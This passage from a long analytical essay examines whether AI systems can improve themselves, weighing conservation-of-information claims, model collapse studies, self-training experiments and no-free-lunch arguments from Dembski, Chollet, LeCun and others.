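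AI has since met that challenge. An interviewee in Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026) reports that systems built on language models have proved mathematical results that had been open for 50 years, and calls the proofs very creative. These systems, the interviewee says, combine a language model with symbolic software, which follows formal rules of logic. Dembski could reply that people wrote the rules, but those people did not know the proofs, just as the programmer of the shortest-network program did not know its solutions. The proofs don't contradict the conservation theorems, because any result that can be proved already follows from the axioms, but they do show that the conservation theorems are a poor guide to what AI can discover.

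### The York University post

*Model Collapse without Human Intelligence*, an August 2026 post on a computing site at York University in Toronto, applied Dembski's 2025 monograph to language models. The post has no byline, but its author is almost certainly Jonathan S. Ostroff. The site's address contains his initials, JSO, and the next post carries the name "jonathan". York's staff page for Ostroff lists him as an emeritus professor who works on formal methods, the use of mathematics to check that software is safe.

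Ostroff takes conservation of information to mean that functional information stays level or declines "unless it is sustained by intentional input from a conscious intelligence". He quotes Dembski's treasure-map regress and concludes that no number of "training iterations" can raise a model's functional information above the original human input unless a conscious agent steps in.

The passage he quotes doesn't support this, because the *p*/*q* bound it contains doesn't involve consciousness or imply that information declines over time. Ostroff also compares model collapse to error catastrophe, in which repeated copying without enough correction ruins genetic information. But natural selection can provide the correction without being conscious, as selection does in Schneider's ev program.

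A neighbouring post on Ostroff's own site supports the same point. It discusses a test of how well language models play chess. One model, Claude Opus, made legal moves only 8% of the time when it had to work out which moves were legal, but 73% of the time when it was given a list of them. People devised the rules of chess, but an ordinary program can apply them to a new position without anyone's help.

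Ostroff's claim is more moderate and easier to defend. He writes that people may not be necessary for every improvement but seem to be necessary for setting and maintaining the standards that define improvement. Somebody does have to decide that a program should look for proofs rather than, say, long sentences. But once that standard exists, a checker can apply it to any number of proofs that its designers have never seen. Ostroff also allows that the knowledge an AI system uses may come from "other external sources" besides its designers and training data, which could include the world itself.

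### Origin and future supply

These arguments run together two questions. One is where a system's information came from, and the other is whether more can arrive.

Suppose a teacher shows the player on the grid how to walk uphill. Every night after that, the mark jumps to a random cell and the numbers change to match. Each day the player finds the mark, whose location takes 20 bits to specify. After 100 days the player has learned 2,000 bits about where the mark has been, and the teacher knew none of them. Dembski can reasonably ask who taught the player the rule and why the numbers rise towards the mark, but the answers don't limit what the player will learn the next day.

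Ostroff treats extra rounds of training as extra levels of the treasure-map regress. This turns a question about the source of the first map into a prediction about later learning. But the regress only traces information back to its origin, while a model can receive new information at any stage of training.

Dembski describes how Tesla's engineers could not get a self-driving car through a difficult stretch of road in Los Angeles, so they arranged for new lane markings there. He says, fairly, that the software doesn't deserve credit for the car's success on that road. The same reasoning can show how much of a chatbot's ability comes from the people who wrote its training data. But even if everything a system has now came from people, it can still learn something from its next measurement that no person knows.

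Montañez (2026) framed the question more carefully in a talk at Cambridge, *Large Language Models, Model Collapse, and the Conservation of Information*. He asked whether language models are "perpetual information machines" that produce endless correct text from finite training data, and argued that they are not. The data-processing inequality does apply when the data are fixed, and nobody should expect a model to learn facts about the world that its data don't reflect. The answer could be different for a model that keeps receiving data.

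In the dispute over ev, Marks accepted that genomes extract information from their environment. Anyone who argues against self-improving AI then has to explain why machines can't do the same. Dembski gives the practical reason that people still have to turn the messy world into a form that programs can use. That is a claim about current engineering, and no conservation theorem implies that it will stay true.

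## Must a model trained on its own output stop improving?

AI researchers had reasons independent of intelligent design to doubt that a machine could keep improving itself. *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) describes decades of learning programs that did well for a while and then stopped making progress. The most famous were Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko. Some researchers concluded that no program could improve itself without limit, and called the opposite belief the "bootstrap fallacy".

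Hall thought they were generalising too quickly from the programs people had tried. By the same logic, he argued, evolution should have stalled at single-celled life. He also pointed out that science as a whole keeps learning although each scientist's abilities are limited, so a machine that could do the work of the scientific community might keep learning too.

Evolution gets outside feedback from survival, and science gets it from experiments. More recent arguments concern a narrower case, the closed loop, in which everything after the start of training comes from the model itself and random noise.

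### The closed-loop bound

Let X be what the model has to learn, such as the answers to an exam. Let P be the current model, and let Q be the training data it produces. In a closed loop, Q depends only on P and on random numbers unrelated to X. Someone who already had P would therefore learn nothing more about X from Q. In symbols, I(X;Q|P) = 0, where the bar means "given".

We can add up the information that P and Q together carry about X in either order:

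I(X;P) + I(X;Q|P) = I(X;Q) + I(X;P|Q).

The second term on the left is zero and the last term on the right can't be negative, so I(X;Q) ≤ I(X;P). If the next model learns only from Q, the same reasoning applies to it and to every model after it, so information about X can't increase. Holloway applied this inequality to AI in general, where it doesn't always hold.

Suppose someone sets the answers to 1,000 true-or-false questions by tossing a fair coin, so the answer key contains 1,000 bits. A model has learned the first 600 answers and can only guess the other 400, so its average score is 800. It then writes a million practice papers with answers, and a successor trains on them. The successor may learn the same 600 answers or lose some of them. For the other 400 questions, the papers contain only the first model's guesses, about half of them "true" and half "false", so the successor has to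 guess as well. Making the successor larger or training it for longer doesn't raise its average score on those 400 questions.

If a grader who has the key answers one yes-or-no query at a time, the model can ask whether the answer to question 601 is "true" and get one bit from the reply. After 400 such queries it has the whole key. A grader who randomly gives the wrong reply one time in ten still supplies about 0.53 bits per query, so about 750 queries could be enough. But a grader who reveals only whether a whole paper is perfect is almost useless, because the model has one chance in 2^400 of guessing the 400 remaining answers correctly.

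Li, Sun and Deng (2026) prove the general rule in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*. If Z is the current model and S is an outside signal, one round of training can raise the model's information about X by at most I(X;S|Z), the number of bits S provides about X beyond what the model already has. In the example, this limit is 1 bit for a query about question 601 and 0 bits for a query about question 1. Random sampling is still useful because it supplies varied candidates to select from using the signal, just as mutation supplies variants for natural selection.

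Li and colleagues call model collapse the "predicted outcome" of a closed loop. Collapse doesn't follow from the inequality alone, which would still hold if every successor copied all 600 answers perfectly. Decline requires something else, such as copying errors.

### Why copies of copies get worse

A simple example shows how copying errors build up. Suppose people's heights follow a bell curve, also called a normal or Gaussian distribution. A statistician measures 100 people, fits a bell curve to their heights, draws 100 artificial heights from that curve, fits a new curve to those, and repeats the last two steps with each new curve.

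Each fit measures the spread of the sample around the sample's own average. Taken together, the heights are always at least as close to that average as to the true one, so the fit tends to underestimate the spread. With 100 heights in each sample, the expected variance (the square of the standard deviation) falls by 1% per generation. After 100 generations it is 37% of the original, and after 500 it is 0.7%.

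Statisticians usually correct this bias by dividing by 99 instead of 100. That keeps the expected variance constant, but it doesn't prevent collapse. A few runs reach enormous variances and keep the average from falling, while a typical run still loses about 1% of its variance per generation.

The centre of the curve also moves. Without the correction, the curve eventually narrows almost to a single height, which is typically about one original standard deviation from the true average.

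Language models can lose far more than the width of a curve, but the model collapse that Shumailov and colleagues reported in 2024 follows the same general pattern, including the loss of rare cases. Their result became the standard evidence that training on synthetic data (data that an automated process generates) is dangerous.

The danger depends a great deal on whether the real data is kept. Gerstgrasser and colleagues, also in 2024, compared what happens when each generation's output either replaces the old data or is added to it. They found that keeping the real data stopped the errors from growing without limit. The bell curve shows how large the difference can be.

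| Data used for each new fit | Expected variance in the long run, compared with the original |
|---|---|
| 100 artificial heights | 0% |
| 99 artificial heights and 1 new real one | 66% |
| 90 artificial heights and 10 new real ones | 95% |
| All earlier data, starting with 100 real heights, plus 100 artificial ones each time | 98% |

One real height in every hundred is enough to prevent total collapse. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) likewise concludes that 1% real data changes the outcome qualitatively, and that larger batches are no substitute. With 10,000 artificial heights per generation and no real ones, the curve still narrows, but a hundred times more slowly.

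The last row is more surprising, because nobody measures anyone after the start. The original 100 heights become a shrinking share of the data, but each new batch also adds proportionally less to what came before, so the total damage stays small. Keeping the old data still doesn't improve the estimate, because the artificial heights add no information about the population beyond what the 100 measurements contained.

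The bell curve is an unusually well-behaved example. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that even when all data accumulate, avoiding collapse requires mathematical conditions that Barzilai and Shamir identified in 2025. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) studies models that generate images by removing noise step by step. Each generation trains on a fixed share of new real data, and the rest is synthetic. The paper proves that truncation, the error from cutting short a process that is longer in theory, is alone enough to make the model drift from the real distribution.

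Papers also disagree about how much synthetic data is safe, partly because they define collapse differently. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines it as performance that worsens as successive generations use more synthetic data, and warns that even a small proportion can cause it. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) instead compares a model's errors with those it would make after training on the same amount of natural data. By that definition, a model could keep improving and still count as collapsed, because natural data would have improved it more. Such a result is evidence against replacing natural data with synthetic data, but it doesn't show that improvement has stopped.

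### A shrinking share of real data

The computer scientist Hector Zenil and two colleagues have used model collapse to argue against the singularity. Their paper has changed substantially between versions. The current one is Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), *Large Language Models As Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*. (Solomonoff induction is an ideal method of prediction that gives more weight to shorter programs.)

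In their setup, each generation trains on a mixture in which a share α of the data comes from the real world and the remaining 1 − α comes from the previous model. If the new model fits this mixture exactly, its error is 1 − α times the old error. With α constant at 10%, the error would fall by a tenth in every generation.

In an earlier version of the paper, the authors considered what happens if the share shrinks towards zero, which they thought a fully autonomous system would require. They argued that the pull towards the truth disappears, so random errors make the model drift away from it. They concluded that outside data is "a permanent necessity" and that self-training leads to a collapse in diversity rather than an intelligence explosion.

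The current version describes the requirement for a minimum share as too strong. A shrinking share can be enough if the shares add up to infinity. If they are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the error after 99 generations is 1/100 of what it was, and it keeps falling towards zero. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, they add up to only about 0.64, and the error falls towards half its original size instead of zero.

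This calculation assumes that each model fits its mixture exactly. If every generation also adds random errors of the same size, a shrinking share eventually becomes too small to correct them, so part of the earlier argument still holds. The errors get smaller if the training sets grow. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) cites work by Tirer from November 2026 on repeatedly refitted Gaussians. The title of Tirer's work describes collapse as "avoidable even as real data vanishes".

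Zenil and colleagues also corrected their claim about the remedy. In the earlier version, they suggested that systems that reason with causal models and explicit programs could escape the collapse and get new knowledge even from synthetic data. In the current version, they accept that the data-processing inequality applies to these systems too, but the systems may make more of the available information usable with limited computing power.

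The current version also gives outside checks a larger role. The earlier version held that the impossibility results applied everywhere except in formal settings, such as a game engine or a compiler, where a program can test an answer exactly. The current version also counts measurements and experiments as checks, and it states that the absence of people is not the problem. A machine that reads instruments and tests its own hypotheses could be autonomous without being closed. This differs sharply from Dembski's claim that language models need human oracles.

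The closed-loop bound supports the remaining claim, that reproducing one's own output is not in itself a way to improve. The paper's title goes further, stating that the singularity is not near "without symbolic model synthesis". This rules out much less than it seems to, because the paper's definition of symbolic model synthesis covers any system, including a neural network, that builds and tests explicit models. The paper also reports that the developers of leading models, such as Fable and Astra, already use such methods.

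### Models that set their own questions

*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a language model acts as its own teacher. It used R-Zero, a method in which one copy of a model writes mathematics problems and another solves them. The problems have no answer key, so the solver tries each one several times and its most common answer counts as correct. The problem-writing copy gets the highest reward when about half the attempts give that answer, since such problems should be neither too easy nor too hard.

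They ran this loop for 15 rounds on Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, and checked its progress on 500 separate problems with known answers.

| Round | Attempts that were correct | Problems solved at least once in eight attempts | Different correct solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.58% | 73.8% | 2.70 |
| 4 | 42.99% | 75.4% | 2.64 |
| 8 | 38.28% | 68.6% | 2.09 |
| 15 | 28.93% | 55.6% | 1.41 |

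The small rise up to round 4 doesn't violate the bound, because a model can score better by making better use of information it already has. After round 4, the solver became less accurate and less varied. Majority voting probably contributes to this, since a popular wrong answer counts as right and training then makes it more popular.

Wang and colleagues also looked for an early sign that accuracy would stop rising. After each round, they trained a much smaller language model on that round's problems and answers, then measured how much harder it found the next round's text to predict. The difference reached zero at round 3, one round before accuracy peaked. Across six methods of self-training, stopping when the difference had stayed low for two rounds gave an average accuracy of 46.32%, compared with 39.01% without the rule. In a separate test, adding outside problems after the stop raised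 the average on seven mathematics benchmarks by 2.12 points.

The warning signal measures novelty, not information about mathematics. A round of gibberish would also count as novel, because it would be hard to predict. The signal is still useful because these loops tend to fail by repeating themselves.

With all six methods, performance rose, levelled off and then fell. But one of them, STaR, was not originally a closed loop, because it was designed to keep only reasoning that reaches a known correct answer. A lack of outside feedback therefore probably does not fully explain the decline. Training repeatedly on a narrowing set of examples may do damage even when somebody checks the answers.

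Closed loops can also spoil a model's judgement. Li and colleagues trained a model to decide whether responses met a user's requirements, such as being concise. In one variant, the judge had to infer the requirements itself, and each new version learned from the previous version's verdicts. Each version accepted fewer of the same responses, until the judge rejected nearly all of them. Li and colleagues report this from ongoing work and give no figures, so it serves more as an illustration than a measurement. They say it is "precisely" what the bound predicts, but a judge whose standards never changed would also be consistent with the bound. The case does show that a judge's standard can drift even when each round of criticism looks reasonable.

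Other experiments support the same conclusion. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reviews Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers, and reports that the gains level off after a few rounds. It also cites a 2024 study by Huang and colleagues, who found that language models could not reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback and often made it worse. The paper treats model collapse as a separate obstacle, since poor self-criticism and bad data can each limit a model without the other.

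*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) proposes this pattern as a law: "No loop creates capability; every gain is imported." It recommends reporting two numbers for any self-improving system, one for what the loop amplified and one for what it imported, which would make results much easier to interpret. But the law is too strong as a general claim, unless "capability" already includes everything a system could work out with more computing time.

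### Programs that write their successors

A version of the limit also applies to algorithmic information, or shortest-program length. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) discusses a proof by the programmer Matt Mahoney. Mahoney considered a program that writes an improved version of itself, which writes a further improved version, and so on, without outside input. He showed that the algorithmic information in the *n*th version grows only in proportion to log *n*.

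This is because the *n*th version always has a short recipe, consisting of the first program, a fixed instruction to follow the chain of successors *n* times, and the number *n*. Writing down *n* takes about log2 *n* bits, so a billion generations add only about 30 bits.

This is slightly less strict than the older claim that a machine can't produce a machine of greater algorithmic complexity. In a mailing-list discussion, McCabe (2008) quoted Peter de Blanc's counterexample to that claim. A machine makes copies of itself, each with a model number one higher than the last. The machine has infinitely many different descendants, and there are only finitely many programs of any given length, so some of the descendants must be more complex than the original. A higher model number doesn't make a machine more capable, so the example also shows how little algorithmic complexity has to do with ability.

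Yampolskiy infers from Mahoney's proof that recursive self-improvement could yield only a very limited gain in knowledge, which is correct for a program without input. One 30-bit measurement could supply as much new information as those billion generations, but Mahoney deliberately left measurements out. In *Is there a model for RSI?* (Mahoney, 2008), he asked for a simulation in which agents improve without outside information about how to do so. He also ruled out random changes selected by an external standard, so evolution by natural selection would not have qualified.

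The bound also does not account for running time. The essay *contra anton on kolmogorov complexity and recursive self* points out that a successor with almost no additional algorithmic information can be much faster than its predecessor.

Yampolskiy sketches another proof that seems to rule out even this kind of progress. Suppose a program can't solve a problem, then rewrites itself and solves it. The rewriting was part of the solution, so the original program could solve the problem after all, which contradicts the assumption. The argument works only if "can solve" includes everything the program might eventually turn itself into. In that sense, a newborn who will later learn calculus can already do it, so the same argument would rule out human learning.

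### What a closed loop excludes

The bound applies when, after the start, training depends only on the model's existing state and on random numbers that carry no information about X. Under these conditions, the model can still write new problems, criticise its answers, rewrite its own code and argue with a thousand copies of itself. But it can't receive any later signal about X that its starting state doesn't determine. Real data, a measurement, a test result or a user's correction can each provide such a signal.

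The answer key makes it possible to see which changes open the loop. The model again starts with the first 600 answers.

| Addition to the loop | Most it could know of the 1,000-bit key |
|---|---|
| A million more practice papers | 600 bits |
| A vote among 1,000 copies of the model | 600 bits |
| A judge that is a frozen copy of the starting model | 600 bits |
| A grader who answers 100 yes-or-no queries | 700 bits |
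| A second model that knows answers 401 to 1,000 | 1,000 bits |

Li and colleagues include frozen judges among their examples of outside signals, and they stress that a signal has to be stable. A frozen copy of the model can prevent drift and can even restore answers that a later version has lost. But to take the model beyond its starting point, the judge must also contain something the starting model did not.

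The second model shows that it also matters where we draw the boundary. Each model knows 600 answers and can learn 400 from the other, so both improve, although the pair receives nothing from outside. Zenil and colleagues argued in the earlier version of their paper that a group of models training on one another's output is still a closed loop. That is true of the group as a whole, which can't exceed the information its members had between them at the start. But any one member can still improve until it has learned what the others know.

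People can open a closed training loop to outside information without intending to. Much of the AI-written text on the internet is there because somebody chose to publish it. A person who picks the best of ten drafts adds up to 3.3 bits of information, and some of that may be about which draft is accurate or well written. Training on published text is therefore different from training on everything a model produces, even if a model wrote every word. A developer also adds information by running a self-training loop for 15 rounds, testing each version against known answers and keeping the one from round 4, even if the training itself used no outside information.

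## Does the no free lunch theorem rule out general self-improvement?

A training loop with a steady supply of outside information isn't subject to the closed-loop bound, but it might still improve at only a narrow range of tasks. The AI researcher François Chollet argued for a limit of this kind in his November 2017 essay "The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion". He was responding to the idea that an AI slightly better than people at solving problems would soon far surpass human intelligence through recursive self-improvement.

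Yudkowsky, who works on the risks of advanced AI at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quoted much of Chollet's essay in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which the institute published. Chollet wrote that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He said we know this "for a fact" from the no free lunch theorem, because no algorithm can beat random chance across all possible problems. In his view, humans are specialised in being human, just as octopuses are specialised in being octopuses. He concluded that improving an agent's brain can't make it arbitrarily more intelligent, because its body, senses and environment have to develop too.

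The theorem supports only the claim that intelligence is always specialised, which doesn't limit how good a specialist can become. Yudkowsky's example is AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself Go in three days without studying human games and became far better than any person. An AI specialised in AI research would be narrow by Chollet's standard, but it is the kind of AI that an intelligence explosion requires.

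Most of the essay relies on other arguments. Chollet points out that children who grow up without human culture don't develop normal human abilities, and that people with very high IQs rarely have achievements to match. He says that no single brain could design AI, and that civilisation does so using its books and computers. He also argues that when one part of a system improves, other parts become bottlenecks, and that this is why science has advanced at a steady pace despite growing resources.

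These arguments don't depend on the theorem. Yudkowsky answers them separately, for example by asking why the limits of the cleverest chimpanzees didn't stop humans from reaching the Moon. Bottlenecks are still debated. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that friction will keep AI progress closer to linear than exponential, while Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a shortage of data would slow an intelligence explosion but not prevent it.

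### Predicting a coin

Yudkowsky answers the theorem by arguing that we live in a highly ordered world, and he illustrates this with coin tosses. If every sequence of heads and tails is equally likely, the next toss after a thousand heads is still as likely to be tails as heads, so no method of prediction beats guessing. Laplace's rule of succession assumes instead that the coin has a fixed probability of landing heads, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely at the start. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the rule gives heads a probability of (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2), which is 5/6 after four heads and no tails.

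The table compares Laplace's rule with two predictors that never learn. Each figure is the average improbability, in bits, that the predictor assigns to the actual 1,000 tosses, so lower is better.

| Predictor | Fair coin | Heads 73% of the time | Heads 7% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives heads 50% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Always gives heads 73% | 1,172 | 841 | 1,789 |
| Laplace's rule | 1,004 | 846 | 371 |

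Laplace's rule is more flexible than assuming even odds, and this flexibility adds only 4 bits in 1,000 tosses of the fair coin. On the coin that rarely lands heads, it saves 629 bits. People are even more flexible, because they can spot a repeating pattern such as HTTHTTHTT, which Laplace's rule treats as a coin that lands heads a third of the time. Solomonoff induction could in principle learn any pattern that a short program generates. So although no method works in every conceivable world, some methods work in far more of the orderly worlds than others do.

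This answers the claim that the theorem disproves general intelligence, but it doesn't settle how wide a range of problems one kind of intelligence can solve in our world. Yudkowsky points out that people can function on the Moon, where none of their ancestors lived, because past experience is still a guide to the future there. But an orderly world can contain problems that almost no method can solve. A short program and a key are enough to generate an encrypted file of a million zeros, but the file looks like noise to anyone without the key. Yudkowsky doesn't claim to have addressed such problems, since he says he is testing Chollet's arguments and not making the whole case for an intelligence explosion.

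### Chollet's later position

Two years later, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet conceded that the theorem assumes a uniform distribution over problems, which the tasks relevant to our universe would not fit. He then asked whether human intelligence would extend to every task in the universe or only to those that matter to humans. Answering that question requires evidence about people and tasks.

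He now works on systems that improve through experience. His research lab, Ndea, wants to build an AI that discovers new abstractions as it solves problems and adds them to a library for later use, according to the technology news site The Decoder. This is a form of self-improvement, though it need not lead to an intelligence explosion.

Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* quotes a recent post in which Chollet calls intelligence a "conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He means the efficiency with which a system turns experience into an understanding of new situations. He compares increasing it to making a ball rounder, where after a certain point there is little left to gain. Towell reports that Chollet thinks people are already close to the limit.

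This argument doesn't need the no free lunch theorem. It also implies a limit only on efficiency, so a machine with a nearly perfect conversion ratio can still become more capable by learning from more experience. Chollet answers that people can get most of a machine's advantages in speed and memory by using tools.

Towell uses the theorem against Chollet, arguing that it "guarantees" human intelligence is poor at problems evolution never tested, such as predicting how proteins fold. But the theorem guarantees only that any given method does poorly on some possible problems, and it doesn't show which ones. Decades of attempts showed researchers that predicting protein folding was hard for people, and the success of DeepMind's program AlphaFold showed them that a machine could do much better.

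### The Famine of Forte

The *p*/*q* bound in Montañez's *The Famine of Forte* implies that when targets are rare, any one method has a good chance of success on only a small share of the possible problems. He also shows that, however large the space, a single fitness function can raise the chance of success per look to *q* for at most 1/*q* positions of a single target. On the grid of 1,048,576 cells, one fixed set of directions can therefore give at least an even chance per look for at most two positions of the mark.

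The bound also holds when the strategy varies instead of the problem, as in Dembski's search for a search. An AI that rewrote its own methods at random would therefore almost never find a much better one for a hard problem.

A system whose problems all come from one world may need to handle only a small share of the possibilities. Suppose a chemist wants to know whether a pure substance is solid or liquid at each of 100 temperatures, but can test only seven of them. There are 2^100 possible patterns of solid and liquid. Seven tests with two possible results each can turn out in 128 ways, so no method can reliably identify more than 128 patterns, about 1 in 10^28 of the total.

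But the substance has a melting point. It is solid below that temperature and liquid above it, which leaves only 101 patterns. The chemist can test a temperature in the middle, discard the half that can't contain the melting point, and repeat. Seven tests are always enough to find it. This method works on every pattern the chemist will meet, even though it would fail on almost every conceivable one.

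Montañez's limit based on mutual information is more relevant to such a system because it accounts for the information the system has about the problem. He considers a learner that has to classify 100 cases and passes if it gets at least 90 right. If all 2^100 answer keys are equally likely, a blind guess passes with a probability of about 1 in 2^56 (Montañez puts the difficulty slightly higher, at 59 bits). With 28 bits of information about the key, the learner's chance of passing can't exceed 29/56, or 52%. The theorem therefore sets the minimum information needed for a given chance of success, and a system that can run experiments may be able to gather that much.

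Montañez comes close to Dembski's reasoning when the paper says that a seemingly lucky match between a method and a problem "calls for further explanation" and counts as evidence against blind matching by independent mechanisms. That is reasonable, but in AI such matches usually arise because developers try methods on the problem and keep the ones that work. A self-improving system could do the same.

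### Simple data

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that one learning method can succeed on so many real problems because real datasets have much less algorithmic information than random ones, and neural networks are biased toward simple patterns.

If 1,000 yes-or-no labels came from tosses of a fair coin, the chance that some program of 900 bits or fewer could reproduce them would be at most 1 in 6 × 10^29. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of real datasets, including collections of photographs, to far below their original size. This is overwhelming evidence that these labels were not drawn uniformly at random. Goldblum and colleagues also proved a no free lunch theorem in which learning fails because random labels can't be compressed.

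To test how widely the preference for simplicity helps, they turned each row from tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and advertising clicks into an image, with one pixel for each column. They then trained networks designed for photographs on these images. The networks performed well even though their design relies on neighbouring pixels being related, which was no longer true. The preference for simple rules accounted for almost all of this success.

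Language models are also biased towards simple patterns. Goldblum and colleagues measured the probabilities that GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, gave to number sequences generated by formulas of different lengths, including short ones that produce sequences such as 0, 3, 8, 15. The probabilities fell exponentially as the formulas grew longer, and larger versions of GPT-3 had a stronger bias towards simple sequences. Even untrained GPT-2 models with random settings tended to produce simple sequences.

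They also consider a program that chooses its own learning method. If it tries 100 million models on 20,000 test cases and keeps the best, there is a more than 99% chance that this model's score on those cases is within 3.4 percentage points of its true accuracy. Picking one model from 100 million takes only about 27 bits of information, so a fairly small test set is enough to choose among a very large number of models. This guarantee applies only to new cases of the same kind, and the program still needs a source of test cases.

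In 2016 Montañez wrote that researchers would have to keep inventing new algorithms or move to flexible models with many adjustable settings. Goldblum and colleagues describe a shift towards flexible models, in which the transformer, the type of network behind GPT-3, replaces separate methods for images, text and tables. They conclude that the no free lunch theorems are no argument against automating machine learning or science.

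Their evidence is strong for the kinds of data they studied, but those datasets probably aren't a fair sample of all problems, because people tend to publish data in which they expect to find a pattern. A self-improving AI would also have to work on the problems that remain after the easy patterns have been found.

Simplicity also helps less with search than with prediction. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, prove that some search methods outperform others under any distribution that fails Häggström's shuffling condition, but the advantage may be small. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, studied a distribution that gives more weight to functions with shorter programs. They found a free lunch, but under weak assumptions no algorithm could do much better than random search.

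The grid shows that a problem can be simple to describe but hard to search. If the grid is blank except for one marked cell, a short instruction and 20 bits giving the cell's position are enough to describe it. But a player who can only look at cells one at a time has to check about half of them on average. To search efficiently, the player needs the values of cells already checked to give clues about where to look next, as they do on a smooth landscape. This matters for self-improvement because improving an AI is partly a search for better designs.

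### The argument returns

The claim that intelligence can't be general became prominent again in December 2025, when Yann LeCun, then Meta's outgoing chief AI scientist, called general intelligence "complete BS" on a podcast. Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?* (2025) quotes him at greater length, saying there are "lots of mathematical arguments" that people only seem general because they can't imagine the problems beyond them.

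The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports the reply from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Hassabis accepts that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but says LeCun confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In his view, brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines, which could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data.

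LeCun and three colleagues responded two months later in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They point out that real systems never have unlimited time and memory, which is a fair answer to Hassabis. They also use the no free lunch theorem to argue that true generality isn't feasible. In their restatement of the theorem, a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each.

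This argument is different from the theorem, and it works only if the tasks share no structure. A child who learns long multiplication can solve countless multiplication problems without studying each one. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training on several tasks can improve performance when the tasks have something in common and worsen it when they compete.

They propose aiming for an AI that can learn to exceed people at anything people can do, and at useful tasks people can't do. Such an AI would be able to surpass people at AI research. As they use it, the theorem affects what to call advanced AI and how to build it, but it doesn't keep AI near the human level or stop it from improving itself.

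### What a valid argument would have to show

The objection to the uniform average doesn't apply to every no free lunch theorem. *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020) presents versions that assign no probabilities to problems and still prove that every learner fails at some task another learner can master. But *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* points out that failing at some conceivable task needn't matter. It then raises the question of whether a stronger theorem might show that performing well is very hard even in most environments.

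A valid argument against general self-improvement would therefore have to show that the tasks AI systems meet, such as writing programs, proving theorems and designing experiments, have no useful patterns left to find, or that getting better at some of these tasks makes a system worse at others. Showing that some such trade-offs exist is not enough, because a system may avoid them by becoming larger or by handing a task to a specialist program it has written.

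*Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Godel-Tarski-Lob Limits* (2026) avoids the uniform average by fixing one distribution of tasks. The paper proves that if each version of a system can do everything the previous one could, the gains in the share of tasks it solves must eventually shrink towards zero, because the share can't exceed 100%. A system could satisfy this theorem and still approach a perfect score, for example by solving 50% of the tasks, then 75%, then 87.5%. The theorem also doesn't specify when the gains start to shrink, so they could grow for many versions first.

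For recursive self-improvement, the most important task is AI research. A system could be very bad at many other tasks and still design a better successor. Ruling that out would require evidence that each improvement makes the next one harder to find, and that the difficulty grows faster than the system's ability. Chollet's argument about bottlenecks is of this kind, and measurements of AI research can test it without the no free lunch theorem.

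## Can a system gain ability without gaining information?

Under the closed-loop bound, a model could not learn the last 400 answers to an exam whose key came from coin tosses. Suppose instead that the exam asks whether 1,000 particular ten-digit numbers are prime. A model that has learned 600 of the answers can work out the other 400 without a grader, as long as it knows what a prime number is. It only has to divide each number by the primes below 100,000, which takes at most 9,592 divisions per number.

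The model's average score rises from 800 to 1,000, but by Shannon's measure it has gained no information. The definition of a prime leaves no uncertainty about which numbers are prime, so the new answer key has an entropy of zero bits. The closed-loop bound still holds, but only because there was no information to gain.

### Proof by trying everything

Any theorem also has an improbability of zero bits, because it is certain given the axioms and the rules of deduction. Medawar's law was about this kind of reasoning.

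Proofs needn't contain much algorithmic information either. Imagine a program that lists every possible string of symbols, shortest first, and runs each one through a proof checker until it finds a valid proof of a given statement *s*. The program needs only the statement and some fixed instructions for listing and checking strings. So if π is the first proof it finds,

K(π) ≤ K(*s*) + *c*,

where *c* depends on the instructions but not on the statement. Even if the shortest proof of a one-line theorem takes a thousand pages, it has scarcely more algorithmic information than the theorem.

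Nobody could find a long proof by testing every possible string. With 100 possible symbols, there are 10^200 strings of just 100 characters, and a computer that tested a billion a second would need about 3 × 10^183 years to test them all. Entropy and algorithmic information don't account for running time, so by either measure someone who has the proof has hardly any more information than someone who has only the axioms and the statement.

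### A product of two primes

The number 8,051 is the product of two primes, 83 and 97. A person who divides it by each prime in turn, starting with 2, will find them on the 23rd division. Since the product determines its factors, that person gains no information in Shannon's sense.

They do gain an ability. In RSA, a widely used encryption scheme, the product and a second number, which could be 5 here, are public. To send the message 7, anyone can calculate 7^5 = 16,807, divide by 8,051 and send the remainder, 705. The recipient raises 705 to the power 3,149, divides by 8,051 and gets the remainder 7. The exponent 3,149 is easy to calculate from the two primes, because 5 × 3,149 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 82 × 96.

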